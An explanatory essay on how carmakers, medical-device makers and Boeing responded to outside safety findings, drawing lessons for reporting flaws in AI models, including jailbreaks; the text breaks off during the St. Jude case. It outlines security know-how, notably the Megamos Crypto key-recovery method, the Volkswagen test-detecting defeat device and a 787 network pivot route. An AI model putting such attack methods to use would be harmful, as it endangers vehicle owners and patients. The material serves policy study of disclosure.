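# How Manufacturers Responded to Outside Safety Findings, and What AI Flaw Reporting Can Learn

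## What is an outside safety finding, and what counts as a genuine fix?

An outside safety finding is evidence of a safety or security fault in a product that comes from someone who does not work for the maker. University researchers, hired testers, ordinary users and accident investigators have produced such findings about cars, medical devices and aircraft. Some makers repaired the fault within a day. Others denied that it existed, fixed it without announcing it, or sued the person who found it. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now receive similar findings, and the older industries have had much longer to work out what makers should do when an outsider reports a fault.

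Shortly before midnight on 20 November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah emailed Subaru's security staff. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* (2025) recounts that they had got into a website Subaru employees used to run its connected-car service. From there they could locate, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru replied at 7:40 the next morning. By four that afternoon the company had fixed the flaw, and the attack no longer worked. Curry published his account two months later, and a Subaru spokesperson gave the car news site Motor1 a statement about it.

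Subaru could have responded to that email in several other ways. It could have ignored it, replied that the website worked as intended, or had its lawyers threaten the two researchers under anti-hacking law. It could have made a quiet fix, correcting the fault without telling users, regulators or the public about it, or it could have repaired the website and written to every owner. Because the fault was on Subaru's own server, one change protected every car at once. A fault inside the cars might have required a recall, which is a formal campaign, reported to a regulator, to repair, correct or withdraw products already sold. A recall doesn't always require a visit to a garage, because an over-the-air update (new software that the maker sends to the product remotely) can count as one. In aviation, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that operators correct an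 unsafe condition before they continue flying.

Most reports are less dramatic than Curry's, and many are received worse. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), reported one real fault to many organisations and recorded the responses. The fault let any customer of seven web-hosting companies send email in another customer's name that passed the standard authenticity checks. One of the seven companies fixed it. Most of the others did not reply or called the behaviour "by design". One wanted the researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from publishing until the fault was repaired, even if the company never repaired it.

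The same researchers then wrote to 89 Dutch municipalities about a similar fault at a software supplier, and found little connection between replying and fixing the problem. Some municipalities fixed it without replying, and others replied but fixed nothing. A reply is therefore weak evidence of a repair, and the lack of one doesn't rule a repair out. Around the same time, eleven municipalities searched the national population register for the person who had reported the fault.

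### Who finds faults, and with what access

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sorts the people who evaluate AI systems by their independence from the company: its own staff, contractors, and researchers who have no contract with it. Outside findings come from the last two groups, and those with the most access are often the least free to discuss what they find. A contractor may see source code and internal documents, but the contract can restrict publication. An independent researcher usually starts with the same access as any customer. Curry, for example, bought a 2023 Impreza for a parent, with permission to try hacking it, and did the rest of the work over the public internet. Users see the product fail but may not know why. Accident investigators tend to arrive after the harm, but they can examine the wreckage and often have legal power to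 demand records.

Outsiders can see even less of an AI model. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that most consumer models run on the company's servers and that users cannot see which version they are using. Some companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report faults, but they set the terms and decide which faults qualify.

The number of outside finders has jumped. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted the people and organisations credited in CVE records, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It found 10,326 distinct finders between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to newcomers. Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These AI counts are lower bounds because most records don't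 list a tool.

### Vulnerabilities, defects, incidents and flaws

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use to make a product do what its maker did not permit. The CVE definition, which Cattell and colleagues quote, also requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

A safety defect is a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of injury, even without an attacker, and the law can require the maker to act on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, motor vehicle safety means protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator explained how it applies this definition to software. The regulator looks at how often a part has failed if nobody knows why it fails, but if engineers know the cause, a defect exists even before anything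 has failed. In a case about engine fires, a court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries was an unreasonable risk.

One fault can be both a vulnerability and a safety defect. NHTSA considers vulnerabilities in automated safety technology to be safety defects when they pose an unreasonable risk, although in 2016 it put off detailed guidance on cybersecurity. The flaws in Subaru's website are an arguable case. Reading a stranger's location history is a grave invasion of privacy but doesn't cause a crash. Starting an engine from another country is closer to a safety defect, and NHTSA has left open the possibility that external software that connects to a vehicle counts as vehicle equipment.

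*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. A defect can be present in a million cars for years without causing an incident, and some incidents involve no defect, as when a driver falls asleep and crashes.

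An AI flaw is any reproducible unsafe or unintended behaviour of an AI system. Flaws include security vulnerabilities and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse). They can also occur without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives dangerous mental-health advice to someone who asked in good faith.

The word "reproducible" matters because everyone expects these systems to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a complaint that a spam filter let through one unwanted email is of little use, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once, so a single error rate isn't enough to decide what deserves a report. Their proposal to extend disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws starts from this problem.

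### How coordinated disclosure works

Finders once had two main ways to disclose software flaws. In direct disclosure, the finder told the company privately and the two negotiated. Nobody else might ever hear of the flaw, and the company could choose to do nothing. In full disclosure, the finder published everything at once, sometimes without warning the company. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a main reason for publishing this way was to deter companies from refusing to cooperate. But it put users at risk, because attackers could read the details before any repair existed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also records this concern.

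Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The company still faces the threat of publicity but has time to fix the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and companies, has done this since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

The most recent official advice on the procedure is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. In outline, the steps are as follows.

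1. Report. The finder sends the maker a description of the fault, ideally with a minimal demonstration. If the maker cannot be reached or will not listen, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.
2. Acknowledgement. A person at the company answers. CISA suggests two to three business days; the international standard that van Hove and colleagues cite allows seven calendar days.
3. Reproduction. The company's engineers check that the fault is real. A report they cannot reproduce usually stops here, rightly or wrongly.
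4. Severity rating. The company estimates how much harm the fault could do and places it in the queue. CISA warns against assuming that customers have other protections in place.
5. Fix. Engineers write a correction, or a workaround if they cannot correct the fault yet. CISA advises them to let the finder try it before release, and to look for other faults of the same class.
6. Publication. The company, the finder or both publish an advisory that anyone can read, with a CVE number so that others can refer to the same fault.

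The finder commonly gives the company 90 days to fix the flaw. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith, because testing can involve acts that a prosecutor might treat as illegal hacking.

The arrangement assumes that nobody else will find the fault while the company works on it. That used to be a reasonable assumption. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. The assumption looks less safe now. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used web programming language, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed silence ended.

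### Four tests of a genuine fix

A company can go through all six steps and still leave most of its customers in danger. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists deployment separately, after publication, because writing a correction and getting it into products are different jobs, often done by different people. A fix is genuine only if it passes four tests.

1. The change removes or contains the hazard. Containing it might mean switching off the dangerous function until a proper repair is ready. Corrections do fail here: Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.
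2. The change reaches the products in use. In large organisations, a correction for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.
3. The people affected learn of it. That means owners or patients, and also the hospitals, airlines and regulators that have to act on the news. CISA tells companies to avoid silent fixes, and cites CERT/CC's observation that customers are far less likely to install a correction when the release notes do not mention the fault.
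4. Someone other than the maker checks the result. It can be the finder, a regulator or an independent laboratory, so long as the maker does not mark its own work.

Suppose a student finds that a phone within ten metres can override the joystick on a company's powered wheelchairs. The company writes new software and lends the student a chair to attack, and the attack fails. All new chairs ship with the new software. A dealer with a cable has to update the 30,000 chairs already sold, but the company sends no instructions to dealers and no letter to owners. This response passes the first and fourth tests but fails the second and third. The company could truthfully announce that it had fixed the fault and that the student had confirmed the fix, even though a stranger could still steer the chairs already sold.

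Some of these tests matter more than others. If the wheelchair company had corrected every chair by an over-the-air update and told nobody, it would have prevented more injuries than a rival that published a frank warning and repaired nothing. Notice and outside checking still belong in the definition, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether the first two tests were met. The owner of a chair that was switched off during the update would also have no reason to ask whether it had been fixed.

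Subaru does well by this standard. Its fix covered every car, and the finders' attack no longer worked afterwards. It did less well at giving notice, since Curry's timeline mentions no message to owners, and the detailed public account came from Curry rather than Subaru.

### Which cases become known

Outsiders know about the Subaru repair because Curry keeps a blog. If someone less interested in writing had reported the fault, it might have been fixed in sixteen hours with no public record, even though it affected customers in three countries. Disputes are easier to find because they lead to court filings, press coverage and sometimes parliamentary hearings, while a smooth repair leaves only an email thread. Any collection of well-known cases therefore makes manufacturers look more hostile than they usually are.

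Software gives some idea of how far off that picture could be. In the sample of vulnerability reports in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the company fixed the fault before disclosing it in 242 cases, about 78% of the total. But a sample of published reports has its own bias because it omits faults that companies fixed quietly and reports that they suppressed. It also omits flaws that finders never reported, and Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them.

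The answer also depends heavily on which reports one counts. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of reports in programmes that selected them carefully, and 5 to 26% of reports that arrived in bulk. They caution that the programmes differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in fix rates to the reporting method alone.

Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, surveyed the 40 companies in Germany's main share index about how they handle outside reports, but only a fifth answered. Public information showed that the share of these companies offering outsiders a way to report had risen from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. Having a published channel does not ensure that reports get resolved, though. In the Dutch test, municipalities with a written disclosure policy solved just under 40% of the reports, compared with fewer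 than 30% for those without one.

Even a complete set of famous cases would be too small to isolate causes. Suppose a carmaker orders a recall in the same week that researchers demonstrate an attack on its cars on television, a regulator opens an inquiry and a large customer cancels its order. Any one of these events might have been enough to prompt the recall, or it might have taken all three, and no second carmaker faced the same week without the inquiry. Internal emails and sworn testimony help more than the outcomes of a dozen more cases would, because they can show which of the three events managers were discussing when they decided.

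## Why did manufacturers deny findings, and what ended the denial?

Letters and sworn testimony of that kind survive for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government files to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. When three hospitals asked about injured patients, AECL replied that the machine could not have overdosed those patients. Volkswagen, the insulin-pump maker Medtronic and Boeing later gave outsiders similar assurances, for quite different reasons.

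### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 had a rotating turntable that put different equipment in the path of the beam. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed a current about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and passed through a filter before anything reached the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

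In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks after her injury, the Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, burned another patient. This time AECL accepted that something had gone wrong. It could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, so it modified the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could only suspect the cause.

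That figure also discouraged the people best placed to find the fault from looking for it. In January 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with striped burns on her hip. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused them, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The staff looked for other explanations, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that, after an improvement of five orders of magnitude, they had not believed a malfunction was possible.

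On 21 March 1986 the machine at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler overdosed a man while treating his back, and he died five months later. The console had shown "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a dose far below the prescription. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, recalled asking about other accidents and being told that AECL knew of none. The company already knew about the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had sued four months earlier. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second man, who died within three weeks.

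Hager shut the machine down and worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Both times she had entered X-ray mode by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to electron mode. They found that the malfunction depended on how quickly she made the correction. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished within that time, one part of the program missed the change. The beam stayed set for X-rays while another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Hager practised until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. When an AECL engineer phoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type quickly. AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

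AECL had denied for ten months that the machine could overdose anyone, but it dropped that position within two days of the second Tyler accident. A burn can have many causes, but an overdose that can be produced on the maker's own machine with a sequence of keystrokes is hard to dispute. The denial lasted ten months partly because AECL was poorly organised and partly because it trusted the software. FDA investigators pointed out that the company had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. An AECL manager also testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether that problem was related to the deaths in Tyler.

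Agreeing on a repair took much longer. In its first letter to hospitals, on 15 April 1986, AECL told them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard. It required a second notice and a corrective plan, which it sent back with questions or objections five times between July 1986 and April 1987. When the FDA asked how AECL had tested the software, AECL replied that no single test plan existed. AECL also wanted to let operators continue after some dose faults by pressing one key, but the FDA insisted that such faults stop the treatment completely.

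Meanwhile, a second software fault caused an overdose in Yakima on 17 January 1987. The program used a counter to show whether the turntable's position still needed checking, and any number except zero meant that it did. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. A man who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died that April from complications related to the overdose. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but nine months after the second Tyler overdose, AECL had not yet installed them.

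In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. One FDA official was "not convinced" that the software was free of other dangerous faults, so the regulator demanded hardware protection too. In March AECL, the regulators and the hospitals that used the machine met and reached a consensus in one day, although AECL still refused to let the hospitals see its source code. The final plan of July 1987 included a separate circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse and a sensor to show operators the turntable's actual position. A consultant to the Hamilton hospital had recommended that sensor in September 1985.

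Hardware safeguards of this kind work even against faults that nobody has found. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago discovered the same software fault in the older Therac-20. Students had been triggering it for years, but the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

### Volkswagen's diesels, 2014 to 2015

The engineers Hager had to convince did not understand their own machine, but Volkswagen had built the fault in its diesel cars on purpose. Researchers at West Virginia University tested a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 for a nonprofit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The Volkswagens' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage health, were far higher on the road than in the laboratory. EPA's *Learn About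 Volkswagen Violations* puts these emissions at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving.

The cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected an official emissions test. The test follows a fixed schedule on rollers in a laboratory. The software compared the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with that schedule, and turned the emission controls fully on only when they matched. Repeating the standard test would therefore have given a clean result every time. The university's researchers found the discrepancy because they also drove the cars on the road.

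Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. It told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the figures, then recalled cars for a software change. California's Air Resources Board retested cars with the new software and still found excessive emissions. According to US criminal charges reported by DieselNet, engineers added a feature in 2014 that used the steering wheel's angle to recognise a test more reliably. They installed it in existing cars through updates that Volkswagen presented to regulators as improvements in durability and emissions.

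No carmaker can sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2015 the EPA and California told Volkswagen that they would not approve its new diesel models until it explained the test results. Volkswagen admitted in early September that the defeat device existed. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* presents the admission as a response to that demand.

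Reproducing the fault had ended AECL's denial, but it could not end Volkswagen's, because Volkswagen already knew about the fault. In the eighteen months between the university's results and the admission, the company gave a new explanation for each new measurement. The denial ended when continuing it meant that regulators would withhold approval. California's retests still mattered, because without them the regulators would have had little reason to withhold approval and Volkswagen could have contested the decision. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and importing cars by means of false statements. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* gives the penalty as $2.8 billion.

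The admission did not lead to a repair either. California rejected Volkswagen's proposed recall plan for its two-litre diesels in January 2016, and the EPA agreed with the decision, according to its *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The later civil settlement required Volkswagen to take the cars off the road or reduce their emissions.

### Medtronic's insulin pumps, 2011 to 2019

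The argument over Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps was mostly about how likely an attack was. Patients could control these pumps with a small wireless remote, and the pumps also exchanged data with blood-glucose meters. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that a stranger could send commands to the kind of pump he wore. Medtronic said the risk was very low and that it knew of no attack on a patient, but it did not dispute that wireless tampering was possible in principle.

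That position was defensible in 2011. An attacker needed expertise and had to be near the patient, while the pumps helped thousands of people control their diabetes every day. A frightening warning might have led some of them to stop using their pumps. But the lack of reported attacks was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because an insulin overdose caused by an attacker would look much like an ordinary dosing mistake.

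Two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, later built a phone app that could command a vulnerable pump to give or withhold insulin, and they demonstrated it to FDA officials shortly before the recall. The weakness was much the same as before, but anyone who could use a phone could now exploit it. On 27 June 2019, Medtronic announced a recall of the pumps and offered patients alternatives. The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security published warnings the same day (Cato, 2019, *Cybersecurity Fears Lead to Insulin Pump Recall*). The timing suggests that the demonstration helped to change Medtronic's position, but it cannot show whether the company was responding to the app or to pressure from the regulator.

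American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reports that Medtronic could not fix the MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps with a software update, and that about 4,000 patients in the United States were using them. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) lists every software version of several models. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, although American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks* says the agency knew of no patients harmed by the weakness.

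The design of the pumps may help explain why Medtronic resisted for so long. A maker that can send new software to its products overnight risks little more than embarrassment by admitting a flaw. Medtronic would have had to replace the hardware, so it had good reason to keep describing the risk as remote until somebody made that description hard to defend.

### Boeing's 787, 2019

In September 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a consultant at the security company IOActive, used a Google search to find a Boeing server open to the internet. It held software for the 787, including code Honeywell had written for the aircraft's maintenance system. He reported it to Boeing, which answered in under two hours. Boeing said it already knew about the server and was closing it, and the whole exchange took about a day. In April 2019, IOActive began to analyse the code.

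The 787 has one network for passenger entertainment, another for the crew and maintenance staff, and a third for the avionics that fly the aircraft. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) describes how an attacker might move from the first to the third. The attacker would take over a device on the first network, such as the entertainment system, and find a permitted route through a firewall to the maintenance system. Several programs there could write data beyond the memory set aside for it, an error that can let an outsider run commands. The attacker could then use the maintenance system's normal connections to send false software or maintenance instructions to the avionics. IOActive conceded that this last step might fail if the critical units checked the digital signatures of new software.

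Boeing and Honeywell finished their own analysis in July 2019. They confirmed that the errors were in the code, but Boeing said it had failed to build a working attack and that other protections would stop one. Santamarta presented the findings in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Boeing called the presentation "irresponsible and misleading" and complained that IOActive had examined only one part of the network with "rudimentary tools".

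Boeing had a good case. Its cybersecurity engineer Mike Vanguardia told Smithsonian magazine (*Will Your Airliner Get Hacked?*) that the company had spent three or four months and millions of dollars on tests in the laboratory and on an aircraft. Boeing gave the results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Homeland Security. An FAA spokesperson told reporters that the agency was "satisfied with the assessment of the issue" (Fox Business, *Leaked Boeing code points to potential 787 Dreamliner security risks*). Boeing's engineers told The Register (*WTF is Boeing on?*, 2019) that the exposed server had held unfinished software and that they had since corrected the errors. They also said that hardware filters let only data pass between the networks and blocked commands. A switch in an airliner's wheels also prevents anyone from loading new avionics software during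 flight.

Santamarta told the audience, "We have confirmed the vulnerabilities, but not that they are exploitable." An error in one program may not endanger an aircraft if another layer contains it, and a manufacturer has reason to keep the details of that layer from attackers. If Boeing's description of its defences is accurate, the 787 meets the first test of a genuine fix, because those defences contain the hazard.

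Nobody outside Boeing and the government could check the description. IOActive had no 787 and no access to a laboratory that reproduced the plane's systems, and it ruled out testing anywhere unsafe. It asked Boeing which version of the software Boeing had tested, how, and what the protections were. Boeing wanted a confidentiality agreement first, and IOActive signed one. Santamarta writes in *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (2022), a post on his blog Reversemode, that no technical discussions followed. IOActive offered to help reproduce the attack in Boeing's laboratory, but Boeing declined.

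The version number mattered because, if Boeing had tested newer software, its attack might have failed only because programmers had already removed the errors. That would not have shown that Santamarta was wrong about the version he had, which dated from early 2016 and contained none of the protections against such errors that IOActive looked for. Boeing would not tell IOActive whether it had added protections later. AECL's engineer had also failed to reproduce the fault in Tyler until Hager explained on the phone how fast he had to type. IOActive never learned enough about Boeing's tests to tell whether those tests had missed something similar.

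The FAA's assurance is evidence for Boeing's conclusions, but perhaps weaker evidence than it appears. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2020 that FAA inspectors did not search aircraft designs for cybersecurity problems themselves. They relied on the manufacturer to identify the problems, explain the protections and report the test results. This describes aircraft certification in general, so the FAA's review of the 787 findings may have gone further. But the public could not tell how far the agency had tested Boeing's conclusions rather than simply accepting them. The public also had less reason to trust Boeing at the time, because the 737 MAX was grounded after two fatal crashes.

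Testing a real aircraft does not settle such a dispute if nobody can publish the results. In 2016 a team led by the Department of Homeland Security remotely broke into the systems of an older Boeing 757, parked at an airport, within two days. Boeing said that the test had identified no cyber vulnerabilities in any of its aircraft. Because the technical details remained classified, other researchers could not judge who was right.

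Boeing did change how it deals with researchers. It set up a formal channel for reports and a council where researchers could work with its engineers. Vanguardia has called the 2019 dispute a turning point. Boeing's disclosure policy now promises not to sue researchers over accidental, good-faith violations. Santamarta writes that he never heard from Boeing again. In 2022, after a similar experience with another avionics maker, he announced that he had no plans to do more aviation security research.

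### Who could repeat the test

What could end a manufacturer's denial depended on the reason for it. AECL's engineers seem to have believed that an overdose was impossible, so a demonstration was enough to correct them. Volkswagen knew the truth and gave way only when it risked losing sales. Medtronic had accepted that an attack was possible but thought it unlikely, and a cheap, simple attack undermined that judgement. Boeing, which may have been right, never withdrew its denial.

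An outsider can rarely tell at the start whether a manufacturer's denial is sincere. AECL and Volkswagen both answered with technical explanations, and in 2014 nobody could have known from Volkswagen's letters that the company was lying. It therefore makes sense to start with a joint attempt to reproduce the fault, which will satisfy an honest manufacturer and deprive a dishonest one of an excuse. If that does not settle the dispute, someone with power over sales has to repeat the test. California's regulators followed roughly this order. They let Volkswagen explain itself and try a repair, then retested the cars before threatening to withhold approval.

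All of this depends on access to the product. Hager had a Therac-25 in his department, the West Virginia researchers could drive a Jetta on the road, and Radcliffe was wearing the pump. Santamarta would have needed an airliner worth about $150 million or the cooperation of the company he was criticising. People who test a hosted AI model are in between, because they can run the product as often as they like but share Santamarta's uncertainty about versions.

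A neutral laboratory could have tried Santamarta's attack against both the 2016 code and the current code in a realistic copy of the 787's systems, and published whether it worked without describing the defences. Santamarta would not have needed his own aircraft. IOActive asked for a third-party check. Vanguardia says Boeing also wanted outside confirmation and presented its findings to others in the industry for that reason, but Boeing had designed and run the tests it presented. Boeing could have told IOActive which version it had tested without revealing how the aircraft protects itself, and that alone would have shown whether the two sides were arguing about the same software.

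## What happened when manufacturers took researchers to court?

Volkswagen and St. Jude Medical, an American pacemaker maker, sued people who had found faults in their products. Volkswagen argued that publishing the fault would help thieves steal millions of cars, which assumed the fault was real. It won an order that kept a research paper out of print for two years. St. Jude sued for defamation, so its case depended on the reported faults being false, but it had to correct one of them within five months.

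### Volkswagen v Garcia, 2013

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. A chip in the key and a unit in the car hold the same secret number, and each sends the other a coded message that only a holder of the number could produce. Many models from Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volvo and Volkswagen used the Megamos Crypto chip, from the Swiss company EM Microelectronic. The chip's cipher, the method for coding the messages, was a trade secret of the French defence company Thales.

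Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham studied the chip after police told them that cars were sometimes stolen in ways nobody could explain. Their 2015 paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describes three ways to recover the secret number by radio. An attacker had to get close to both the car and its key, as a parking valet can.

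One attack exploited how the chip stored the number. The number had 96 binary digits, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. But the chip kept it in six blocks of 16 digits, and many chips in use were unlocked or had a publicly known PIN, so anyone could overwrite one block at a time. The attacker recorded a message from the car, wrote a guess into one block and replayed the message. The chip answered only if the guess matched the original block. Each block had 65,536 possible values, so six blocks needed at most 393,216 guesses. A refined version took 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start several cars.

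A second attack worked because some carmakers had set the first 32 digits to zero, leaving so few possibilities that a laptop could find the rest within minutes. The last attack, on the cipher itself, needed far more computing power and a 12-terabyte table, but it applied to every car with the chip.

The researchers told EM about their findings in November 2012, nine months before they were due to publish at USENIX Security, an academic conference. Six months' notice was common for hardware flaws at the time. The researchers did not tell Volkswagen, which learned of the paper on 23 May 2013 and asked them to leave the cipher out. They refused, and Volkswagen sued the three researchers and their universities in the English High Court.

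The result depended largely on how the researchers had obtained the cipher. English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to learn how it works. For about €50,000, the researchers could have paid a laboratory to slice open the chip and read its circuits under a microscope. They instead extracted the cipher from Tango Programmer, a €1,000 program that a Bulgarian company sold for making car keys. Mr Justice Birss thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He concluded that Volkswagen and Thales would probably win a full trial for breach of confidence. Volkswagen would have had a much weaker claim if the researchers had paid the laboratory, even though the paper would have been just as useful to a thief.

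The judge also had to weigh the public interest. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* quotes a passage in which he recognised the high value of academic free speech but set against it "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He thought responsible academics would have agreed to wait longer. On 25 June he granted an interim injunction that barred the researchers from publishing the key sections until the trial.

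There was a reasonable argument for the order, since nobody could repair the cipher in cars already on the road, and publishing it would have helped thieves for as long as those cars lasted. However, thieves could already buy Tango Programmer. Under coordinated disclosure, a publication date gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry, and the order removed that date. *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called the ruling a blow to progress in vehicle security and to academic freedom.

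The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed but would defer publication (Satter, 2013, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*). Verdult still spoke at the conference that August, but according to Communications of the ACM he could not discuss the flaw in the cipher. The researchers also posted a notice of the injunction (2013) with a cryptographic fingerprint of the banned paper, so they could later prove what it contained. They presented the paper in August 2015. According to the security company Bitdefender (2015), the published version lacked one sentence of the original.

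The delay seems to have changed little for cars already on the road. Verdult and colleagues understood that the industry had acted against the two attacks that relied on badly configured chips. Manufacturers could do this by choosing random secret numbers and locking the chips before they sold the cars. Owners could also lock a vulnerable chip with a suitable radio reader. Following that advice did not require knowing the cipher, so a shortened paper could probably have given it to owners in 2013, but the researchers chose to withdraw the whole paper.

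The cipher attack remained possible because only a complete redesign would stop it. A chip with a well-tested public cipher would have cost at most a dollar more, and manufacturers had two years, long enough to put one into some new models. The published paper still describes the industry as reluctant to switch. Nobody can count the thefts the injunction prevented, if any, because a car stolen with a copied key looks like any other missing car.

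### St. Jude Medical v Muddy Waters and MedSec, 2016

Volkswagen complained that it had heard about the fault late, while St. Jude heard about the faults in its products at the same time as the stock market. The security company MedSec had examined St. Jude's pacemakers and defibrillators, along with Merlin@home, a transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctors. MedSec took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which sold St. Jude's shares short, meaning that it borrowed shares and sold them, and would profit if it could buy them back more cheaply.

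On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters published a report arguing that St. Jude should recall the devices. MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* reports that the company had no prior notice, that MedSec was to receive money from the trade, and that the shares fell 10% that day. They later recovered most of the loss. The report came at a bad time for St. Jude, which had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion. A group of patients sued St. Jude the next day.

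MedSec and Muddy Waters kept the technical details private so that attackers could not use them, which also made the claims hard to check. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran their own experiments and said the results undermined the allegations, according to MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016). They argued that the error messages presented as signs of a crash could also appear when a device was on a workbench and not connected to a heart.

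St. Jude sued on 7 September. Its central allegation was that the defendants had knowingly spread false information to lower its share price (Fortune, *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, 2016). It sought their trading profits and punitive damages, according to Courthouse News. The company said it also wanted to stop others from "circumventing appropriate and established channels" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation, *St. Jude Medical Sues Muddy Waters Over Allegations*, 2016). Muddy Waters replied that companies like St. Jude often tried to silence their critics.

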